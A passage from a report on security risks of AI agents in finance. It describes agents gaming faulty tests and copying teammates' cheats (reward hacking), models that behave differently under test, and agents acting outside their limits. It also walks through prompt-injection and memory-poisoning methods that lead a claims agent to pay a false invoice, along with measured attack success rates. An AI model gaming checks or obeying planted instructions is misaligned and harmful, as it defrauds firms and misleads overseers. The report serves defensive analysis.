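Agents can pick up bad habits from other agents, as employees do from colleagues. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or fitting code to them, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent had to accept a failed test or report the fault. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked, and about 80% of these ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

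When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

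Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later workers from cheating. An AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a copy of a model can sometimes catch what another copy does wrong. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also noted that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

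The cheating did not always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

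Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result doesn't justify treating the choice of supplier as a control, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

An insurer could easily create its own shared record by letting claims agents look up how the firm settled similar claims. Suppose one old file shows the £900 claim split in two, with both halves marked "paid". If claims work resembles programming in this respect, other agents would be more likely to copy the split, and a later note in the file saying the split was wrong would only partly help. Starting each claim in a fresh session should reduce the risk. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The insurer's nearest equivalent may be to keep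 new payments out of the agents' reference files until staff have checked a sample.

Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It remains unclear how often a first cheat would arise among agents in real use.

### From test environments to a bank

These experiments show that models can break rules without an attacker, but researchers built the scenarios to provoke that behaviour, so the results don't measure how often a bank's agents would do it. For example, multiplying the insurer's 400 daily claims by Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate wouldn't give a valid estimate of misused logins. If one claim in 100 (an invented figure) offered a comparable temptation, there would be four such claims a day. At Mythos 5.2's rate, an agent would then misuse a login about once every eight days, and at Mythos 5's rate, about three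 times every two days. The true share of such claims depends partly on the insurer, since an agent can't misuse a login it has no way to reach.

Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. At 400 claims a day, the insurer handles about 100,000 in a working year. A fault that appears once in 10,000 claims would cause about ten wrong decisions a year, but a test of 1,000 claims would miss it about nine times in ten. The problem is worse if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, because running more tests then doesn't help much.

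The tools also differ. The models in the 2025 simulations could write freely to anyone in the company, whereas the claims agent writes only to claimants and could not have threatened an executive. The equivalents in claims work are less dramatic, such as splitting a claim, treating a missing document as received, or marking a fraud check as done when it was not. An insurer would learn more from testing for these than from another blackmail scenario, and could run the tests on copies of its own old files.

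### How banks reacted, and Nadella's argument

By September 2026, the banking press was reporting on agents that acted outside their limits. On 14 September, *11 ways banks can counter the threat of AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) reported in American Banker that recent analyses had found non-malicious agents able to launch attacks unprompted. On 22 September, *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) discussed the need for banks to defend themselves as agents become faster and more collaborative. The concern at this stage seems to have been mostly with other people's agents. In October, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reported that America's largest banks were preparing for worst-case scenarios as well as trying to prevent them.

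*S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Reuters report from November, describes several mid-sized American banks tightening controls on agents they run in-house. US banks had already been working to stop third-party agents from operating inside customers' accounts or making unauthorised transactions.

On 10 October, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. He said this applies whether or not the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its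 weights. In his view, companies should therefore assume that a model could be compromised and contain it from the start, and the company that supplies the model should not also have authority over what it does.

The controls on what a model can reach and do should therefore sit outside the model. Nadella's seven principles include recommendations that no model check its own work, that every meaningful action leave tamper-proof evidence, and that an authorised person always be able to stop a model mid-task. He also wants people to be able to inspect models' reasoning but would not rely on it alone, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. He offered no measurements of how well the principles work together. Banks already know most of these principles. The insurer's £500 limit, for instance, already sits outside the model.

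Nadella repeated the argument in November at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. In a commentary on the speech, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) compares an agent to a brilliant analyst, who doesn't get signing rights over the bank's treasury account just for being brilliant. Banks treat what people are able to do separately from what they are allowed to do, and they keep a register of who may sign. Neely suspects that most firms have no such register for their agents.

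### Objections to the word "insider"

Calling software an insider suggests that it has motives, which could mislead investigators after a loss. They might ask what the agent was trying to hide, but they would learn more by asking what text it received, who set its limits and why nothing outside the model stopped the payment.

The word "insider" can also obscure the firm's own responsibility. A bank can present itself as a victim when an employee steals from it. But the insurer in the example chose the model, wrote its goal and dropped the second approval for claims under £500, so a false payment results largely from the insurer's own decisions.

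Nadella's argument answers both points. He wants companies to treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not because models are malicious. He also wrote that a model provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. The comparison with employees supports him, since employers are often responsible for what their staff do at work, and a bank that accepted the comparison could not excuse itself by blaming the agent.

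The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) points out that Microsoft sells workplace AI, and that Nadella's advice leaves the cost and liability with the buyers. A bank should bear much of that cost because it should control its own payments. But the bank did not train the model and often can't examine how the supplier trained it. A supplier that knows more about the model's faults should not be able to pass on all the responsibility for them.

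Deloitte uses a more neutral term and advises banks to treat agents as "active operators" within their systems. A bank could design the same limits and logs under that term without implying that the agent has intentions. However, "operator" doesn't convey the risk of a loss through a login the bank issued, as "insider" does.

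## Instructions hidden in documents, messages and data

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an AI agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a login or direct contact with the agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, the attacker only needs to place content where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, email, document or database record. Insurers accept documents from strangers, so an attacker can reach a claims agent by submitting a claim.

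### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

A language model that processes insurance claims receives the insurer's rules and a plumber's invoice as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). With an ordinary database, a programmer can send commands and data separately, so the database never runs a customer's surname as a command. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) attribute prompt injection to language models' lack of any clear mechanism for separating commands from data.

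The program around the model labels some text as the firm's rules, some as the user's request and some as the result of a tool call, and developers train the model to give less weight to instructions in tool results. But the labels are tokens like the rest of the sequence. Training gives the model only a strong tendency to ignore hidden instructions, and nobody can predict which wording will get past it.

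Perfect labels would still leave a problem, because the agent has to act on some of the requests in documents. An invoice normally includes a request for payment by a certain date, and a solicitor may write to ask the insurer to send future post to a new address. A good claims handler follows such requests only if they come from someone entitled to make them. The insurer therefore can't tell the agent to ignore every request in a document. The agent has to judge which ones to follow, and an attacker will try to influence that judgement.

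### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose a claimant invents a leak and uploads an invoice for £500. It also contains a passage meant for the software, in type too small or pale for a person to notice. The insurer's program extracts all the text and adds it to the model's input, after the policy record.

The passage can be subtler than a direct order. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a set of tests for agents, uses 12 attack techniques. One is to invent a series of approvals so that a forbidden action seems already authorized. Another is to add the attacker's goal as the last item of a normal checklist. An invented approval might lead the claims agent to conclude that staff have already inspected the damage and that it can skip the remaining checks.

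The model then writes "approved" in the claim file and calls a tool to pay £450, which is the invoice minus the customer's £50 share. The amount is under the limit, so the payment system sends the money, and the agent has become a confused deputy.

A forged invoice without the hidden passage might also have worked, but it would have had to pass every check the agent makes. An injection can make the agent skip those checks or use tools that no invoice should affect, such as one that changes the bank details on a policy.

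Newer models can be more willing than older ones to accept invented approvals. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model accepted unverifiable authorisation for harmful actions more often than Claude Opus 5 did. The tests used requests from users, so they didn't directly measure how the model responds to hidden text, but an invented approval in an invoice would exploit a similar weakness.

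### What financial agents have to read

An agent with no outside material to read would be fairly safe from injection, but most financial work starts with something an outsider wrote.

| Material | Who can put text in it | Why an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and receipts | Claimants, repairers and anyone who imitates them | To find the amount and date |
| Claim files | Anyone whose letters or reports the insurer has filed | To learn the history of a claim |
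| Emails and chat messages | Anyone who has the address | To handle requests and complaints |
| Payment references | Anyone who sends the customer money | To explain or sort transactions |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and sometimes anyone who can post a comment | To check a business or a price |
| Market data and news | Exchanges, publishers and anyone who can plant a story | To value or trade investments |

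Some of these sources look internal but contain text written by outsiders, so where a firm stores a text is a poor guide to whether an agent should trust it. For example, a stranger can add a payment reference to a bank's own ledger by sending a customer a penny, and a claim file on an insurer's server contains the claimant's words.

Injected instructions can also arrive in screenshots or in comments in program code. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, includes both. It records which channel each injection came through, so a tester can see which channels an agent trusts too much.

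The best-known case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that it let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would therefore not have helped. EchoLeak is good evidence that outside text can take control of a commercial assistant, but this assistant had no payment tool to misuse.

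### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks. Memory poisoning is an attack that places a false entry in these notes to steer the agent's later decisions.

Suppose the insurer lets its claims agent keep notes on repairers. In March, an uploaded document leads the agent to record that one plumbing firm is an approved repairer whose invoices need no date check. Even if the agent refuses the March claim for some other reason, the note remains. In June, another claimant sends an invoice from the same firm, and the agent looks up its note and pays. The June invoice contains no hidden text, so a filter that scans it will not flag it. An investigator would have to identify the note as the cause, then trace it to a document from three months earlier.

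Memory also weakens one of the safeguards in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which limits what an agent may do within one session. The June session includes text an outsider wrote in March, even though it seems to start clean. An insurer that relies on fresh sessions would have to treat the agent's notes as untrusted input, or let only staff add to them.

The main evidence on memory in financial agents is *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of 15 academic designs for agents that trade investments. Wang and Saxena rated three designs (TradingGPT, FinMem and TradingGroup) as high risk because they store what they have read and update themselves from it, and three others as low risk because they have no long-term memory to poison. They also note that losses from a poisoned memory look like ordinary market noise, which delays detection. The ratings are based on published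 descriptions, so they show which designs lack protection but not how easily an attacker could exploit them.

### How often injections succeed

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, gave researchers a common way to measure this rate for banking tasks. It has 97 user tasks in four areas. The banking area simulates an account and includes 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. Each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal is one test, which gives 144 tests in banking and 629 overall. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all tasks, but it would then be useless.

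Alizadeh and colleagues used the banking tasks to study leaks of personal data. Their simulated attacker placed text in the material the agent read, asking it to email an outsider details such as the customer's balance and address. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-4. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most models and about 40% of the time against Llama-4. For most models, the share of the customer's own tasks completed also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points, so even a failed theft could disrupt the service.

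The models' compliance depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Every model except Llama-4 refused every time the attacker used the hidden text to request only a password, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases when the request was for other personal details and no password. The models had probably learned that passwords are sensitive without learning to distrust the source of the request. This matters for payments because a request to pay an ordinary invoice doesn't look sensitive.

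The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. On average, the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They succeeded more often when the customer's task involved retrieving account data or authorising access, and less often when it involved transferring money. The attacker in this study always wanted data, so the lower rate doesn't show that payments are safe. Attacks seem to work best when they resemble what the agent is already doing, so an attacker who wanted a payment might succeed more often against an agent already making one.

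All six models are now old. LivePI, from May 2026, tested newer ones under more realistic conditions. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited sum. They prepared 169 attacks with five goals, including sending money from the wallet and switching off the server's firewall. They counted an attack as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was reached. For goals with a visible effect, they also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

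The table gives the results for each model. The last column excludes the 15 attacks through group chats and is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | All 169 attacks | Email (50) | Files on the server (50) | Without group chat (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 12% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 34% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 50% | 20.8% |
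| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 30% | 22.7% |

Every group-chat attack worked on every model, largely because OpenClaw gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as the user's own requests. The models therefore had little basis for treating a stranger's messages differently from the user's. Emails, by contrast, were labelled as tool results. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 came through group chat. An insurer could make the same labelling mistake by passing claimants' chat messages to its agent under the label meant for staff.

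The closest figures for the claims agent are those for email and files, but they are only a rough guide. The file was a to-do list, which normally contains instructions, so a model may follow it more readily than an invoice. Zhao and colleagues did not report repeated runs, so a rate of 2% from 50 emails means one success. They also used a model from the same family as GPT-5.3-Codex to judge the results. The rates combine all five goals, so they don't show how often an attacker got money.

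### False news without hidden instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent with a false statement that contains no instruction. Wang and Saxena gave three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) an investment to manage and showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They did the same after reading a fake press release from 2000, which cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

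Human investors believed the fake Emulex release too, so the experiment doesn't prove that agents are more gullible than people. The danger is that many agents may react to the same text in the same way at once. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like the tested models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. Real agents would probably differ more in timing and holdings, which should reduce the effect.

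None of the 15 academic designs both recorded where a piece of news came from and required a second source before acting on it. Seven had published working code, none of which could send an order to a broker, so the study concerns research designs, not products in use. But developers copy such designs. TradingAgents, the most popular, had more than 100,000 GitHub stars by October 2026.

A model that ignored every hidden instruction would still have sold in response to the fake headline. Ignoring hidden instructions would not protect the insurer from false data either. If a claimant changes £180 to £480 on an invoice, the invoice contains no hidden instruction, and the insurer could detect the change only by checking another source, such as by calling the plumber.

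### Rates for the models of late 2026

The newest published rates come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor. *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks are modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers had discovered, and their goals include stealing data and manipulating systems. The table shows eight of the 22 models, with PromptArmor's margins of error.

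| Model | Attack success rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error suggest about 200 test runs per model, so the order of the top few is uncertain. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark by how often its attacks succeed, so its attacks are probably stronger than those an average fraudster would send. But the differences between models are far too large to be due to chance, and a bank could cut its risk substantially by choosing its model well.

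A single model can also get very different results on different tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On PromptArmor's tests, the rate for Opus 5 was 10.0%. The tests differ in their attacks, their tools and the safeguards around the model, so none of these figures is a general rate for Opus 5. An insurer would have to test the model with its own documents and tools.

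Developers' own figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, according to Cross. The second score means about one failure in 35 attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat compared the documents available in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of use. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

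### Why a low rate is not enough

A success rate of 2.4% is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2.4%, that comes to 52% after 30 attempts and 91% after 100.

Real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, an older model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% and 99%. The gap probably means that some of the situations tested were very hard to attack even with many attempts, while attacks on others succeeded quickly.

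An agent's setting can affect whether hidden instructions succeed more than the number of attempts does. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

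Each attempt against the claims agent requires a policy and perhaps a stolen account, and a hundred strange claims in a week might attract attention, so an attacker has reason to practise elsewhere first. Anyone can buy access to most commercial models, build a rough copy of a claims agent and try thousands of passages before sending one to the insurer. Wang and Saxena cite a test in which attacks that researchers had refined and then transferred to other models succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

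An average success rate can therefore badly understate the possible loss. Suppose attackers send the insurer ten injected claims a week, each for £450. If 2.4% succeed, the insurer loses about £5,600 a year, which is trivial beside the £80,000 it pays out in a day. If the attackers have found a passage that works every time, the insurer loses £234,000 a year. The same passage may also work on other insurers that use the same model.

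Even if all 129 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that assumes future attackers will do no better than the testers. Willison (2026) made a similar point in June about a trial in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thought training had made these attacks much harder, but he still advised against using an agent in any live system where an injection could do irreversible damage. An instant payment is irreversible, so his advice would rule out the claims agent in its present form.

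People who are paid or motivated to break models tend to succeed. In a public competition, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, trying to take control of an agent without its user noticing (Dziemian, 2026). They succeeded with every model.

### Filters, detectors and training

Defences against injection can work on the text before the model reads it, or on the model itself.

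The simplest text defences change how the program presents a document to the model. The program can put markers around the document and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, or repeat the original request after each tool result to keep the model on that task. A filter searches the text for suspicious patterns, such as a demand to disregard earlier rules. A detector is a second, usually smaller, model trained on examples to recognise injections.

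Alizadeh and colleagues tested several of these defences with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, the detector and the repeated request each stopped every attack. On the larger set of 48 tasks, no defence stopped them all. The detector still reduced successful attacks to nearly zero, but the agent completed far fewer of the customer's tasks. The repeated request lost most of its effect, so a bank that had tested it on only the 16 tasks would have trusted it too much.

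The detector's drawback was partly that it stopped the whole task when it raised an alarm. An insurer could send the claim to staff instead. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims (an invented figure), staff would have about four extra claims to read out of the 400 the agent handles each day. That small amount of extra work would be worthwhile even if the detector caught only some of the attacks.

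Filters have trouble with text that looks different to a person and a machine. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes the use of invisible characters and look-alike letters to get past safety filters. Reading an invoice as an image could expose some mismatches, though a model that reads images can also follow instructions it finds in them. A fake headline is even harder to catch because its text contains nothing suspicious.

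In adversarial training, developers produce large numbers of attacks, see which succeed and train the model to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. The attacker can search for weaknesses on a far larger scale than human testers. OpenAI also reported that its latest models had already achieved top scores on the commonly used robustness tests. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models from that summer, fell for a third of PromptArmor's attacks, so top scores on those tests did not mean that the problem was solved.

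The lower rates for newer models suggest that training helps. GPT-6 Astra's rate on PromptArmor's tests was less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence usually get past filters, detectors and training that stop fixed attacks.

LivePI also tested a defence that combined a pattern-matching filter in front of GPT-5.3-Codex with rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person before it ran. No attack reached its goal, compared with 27.2% without the defence. On a separate set of harmless tasks, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls. Zhao and colleagues had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources that these attacks targeted, and they don't claim that the result would hold for other attacks. The test also doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of the rules, which can stop a payment even after hidden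 text has led the model to attempt it.

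## Whose identity and credentials the agent uses

Hidden text can only make an agent do what the agent's login allows. The login also determines whose name appears in the log after a wrong payment and what a thief could do with the credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that prove an identity to a system).

An insurer can create a service account for its claims agent, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. It can instead let the agent work in an employee's session, the period after login when the system treats every action as that employee's. Or it can issue the agent a token, a piece of data that a system accepts in place of a password. A token can carry delegated authority, an agent's permission to act for a person or firm that has granted it.

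| Arrangement | Who the claims system registers | What the log records | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | The claims agent | The agent's login, but not the person behind the task | All the agent's permissions, until staff change the password |
| Employee's session | A claims handler | The employee's name and no agent | All the employee's permissions, until the session ends |
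| Delegated token | The agent, acting for a named person | Both names, and the task if the token includes it | The permissions listed in the token, until it expires |

### Service accounts, borrowed sessions and tokens

A service account's password often works for months and for every customer. Suppose a thief copies the claims agent's password at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the payment system caps that login at £500 a claim and 60 claims an hour, the thief could still pay out £30,000 an hour on false claims, or £1.89 million by 9 a.m. on Monday. If only the program around the model applies the caps, a thief who logs in directly avoids them.

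Using an employee's logged-in session is quicker to set up than giving the agent its own account, because an assistant that operates a web browser can start work as soon as the employee has logged in. But the agent gains all of the employee's permissions, including ones it doesn't need. A claims handler, for example, may be able to change customers' bank details or open medical reports. The login may have required a code from the employee's phone, but a thief who copies the session afterwards doesn't need the phone. Sharing sessions also weakens separation of duties, because if one employee's assistant enters a payment and another's releases it, the log shows two people even though neither may have looked at the payment.

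Delegated tokens usually rely on OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf without the person's password. RFC 8693, a 2020 extension from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines how to exchange one token for another. Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to settle a claim. The agent sends the insurer's token server the handler's token and proof of its own identity. If the insurer's rules let this agent act for this handler, the server issues a new token that names both and lists what the agent may do. The claims system checks that token before it carries out a tool call.

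The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the handler. The claims system then can't distinguish the agent from the handler, and its log attributes the agent's actions to the handler, as it would with a borrowed session. A supplier can truthfully advertise OAuth support either way, so a bank has to ask whether the product uses impersonation.

### Tokens that expire within minutes

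Celent, a research firm that advises banks and insurers on technology, covered both industries in its 2026 report *Identity and Access Management in Agentic Systems*. According to the summary in Retail Banker International, Celent wants firms to apply least privilege while the agent is running, not only when they set up its account. It describes token exchange under RFC 8693, with short-lived tokens that each cover one task, as the emerging way to do this.

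For the carpet claim, the insurer's token might allow one payment of £130, on that claim number, to the bank account already on the policy, within the next five minutes. A thief who copied it could at most trigger that payment early. The agent handles about 50 claims an hour, so around four such tokens would be valid at any moment. At an average of £200 per claim, they would allow about £800 in payments, while a thief with the service account's password could steal £30,000 an hour.

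The token server then becomes the more attractive target. The agent needs a lasting credential to request its tokens, and anyone who steals that credential can request them too. The insurer gains most if the server checks each request against other records, for example to confirm that the claim exists and is unpaid. Some systems also issue a refresh token, which lasts for weeks or months and is used only to obtain new short-lived tokens. If a thief copies this as well, the five-minute limit gives little protection. Another safeguard ties a token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's server, so a copied token is useless elsewhere.

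None of this prevents prompt injection. A manipulated agent that approves a false £450 claim can obtain a valid token to pay it, so the insurer still needs to limit what an agent with a valid identity may do.

Delegation gets harder when several people share authority. Celent's examples include joint accounts and a company representative who may approve payments only up to a set amount. An agent working for that representative should have the same limit or a lower one, so the token server needs to check both the person's permissions and the agent's, and grant only those that appear in both.

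Access is even harder to control when agents call other agents. A claims agent might call a fraud-checking agent, which calls a third agent to look up repair prices. Under RFC 8693, a token can list every agent in the chain, but the receiving system must base its decision only on the person named and the agent now making the request. The earlier agents are listed only for information. The insurer could reconstruct the chain afterwards, but the standard gives it no way to refuse a request on the grounds that an untrustworthy agent started it. Celent calls this a genuine gap in existing tools. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that American standards-setters treat long chains as an open question.

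### Shared accounts and lost attribution

Suppose an insurer's claims agent, its refund agent and an old overnight program all use one service account because a developer copied the password from one to the next. If that account changes the bank details on a policy, the log can't show which of the three made the change, or whether a developer who knew the password made it by hand. The insurer has lost attribution, the ability to connect an action to whoever took it, and can't recover it by analyzing that log later.

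Sharing the account also makes the insurer slower to respond. Changing the password would stop all three programs, including two that may be working properly, so staff have a reason to wait until they are sure. Monitoring also becomes less useful. A burst of payments at 2 a.m. would be normal for the overnight program but strange for the claims agent, and staff can't tell from the log which one made them because it records both under the same name.

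Giving each agent its own account mostly solves this, but it doesn't settle what counts as one agent. If 20 copies of the claims agent run at once under a single name, the insurer can't tell from the name which copy read the fraudulent invoice. Using a new name for every task would make it difficult to follow an agent's behaviour over months. The insurer could record both a permanent name for the agent and a temporary one for each claim.

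### Agents missing from the inventory

Celent found that at many financial firms nobody can say how many agents have access to the core banking or policy administration system, who set them up, or under whose authority they act. A security chief can usually find out within an hour how many employees have such access. Celent attributes part of the problem to "shadow agents", which business teams commission without telling the staff who manage identities, and says most security leaders in surveys have no formal policy for creating, reviewing or retiring AI identities. Retail Banker International gives no percentages, so the size of the gap is unclear, and Celent sells advice to the firms it describes. But Neely suspected the same problem when he compared agents with a bank's register of authorised signatories.

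Firms build agents in a way that makes them easy to lose track of. The model appears on a supplier's invoice, the program is on a developer's server, and the login is in the identity system, but no single list connects them. When an employee sets up an assistant with their own login, the identity system has no separate entry for it.

The insurer could start from the claims or payment system and list every login that can change it, then find out what uses each one, who owns it and when anyone last reviewed it. This would find service accounts and registered tokens, including those left over from finished projects. It would miss agents that run in employees' sessions, which is a good reason to ban agents from those sessions on any system that moves money.

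Celent argues that weak identity controls are also one reason so many agents still do low-risk work, such as drafting letters. If a firm can give an agent access only through an employee's credentials, it is right to keep the agent away from payments.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the same problem. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, consists largely of questions for industry, such as what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate possible answers.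 NIST has also published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Banks that connect agents to core systems today therefore have no tested official pattern to copy.

### Outside agents in customers' bank accounts

Banks also have to deal with agents that belong to their customers. Software was logging in as customers before AI agents existed. American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* describes how data aggregators, which supply account data to budgeting and payment apps, used to ask people for their bank passwords, log in as them, and copy what was on the screen. Banks complained that this overloaded their servers and confused their fraud detection. An AI agent with the same password can usually send payments in the same session it uses to read balances.

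In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book travel. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reported that Muse reads users' financial data through Plaid, a data aggregator. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. JPMorgan still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which use tokens instead of passwords. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that those two banks had also imposed limits.

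On 22 October, the news site Axios published the first report that banks had found such agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed people who said that major US banks were detecting unauthorised third-party agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their own login details, which most banks' terms forbid. Mills also reported that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centres.

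The next day, Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) relayed confirmation from two people that banks were blocking outside agents. One person in the industry said banks typically flagged and stopped transactions by agents using shared logins. Many other outlets only repeated the Axios story.

Several banks announced the blocking themselves, so the public evidence for it is strong, but the evidence about what the agents did is much weaker. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although it had begun to block outside agents. Charles Schwab's chief executive said he received a daily count of blocked agents and that it was "not many". None of these reports gives how many accounts were affected or how much money was lost, and TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*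 noted that there was no confirmed epidemic of assistants emptying savings accounts.

Mills's sources also said that many banks could not tell whether the user had directed an agent's activity. If they were right, those banks would have had trouble establishing that some agents had acted on their own. A payment the customer requested and forgot, one the agent made after misunderstanding an instruction, and one triggered by an injected instruction would all look much the same to the bank.

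### The arguments over blocking customers' agents

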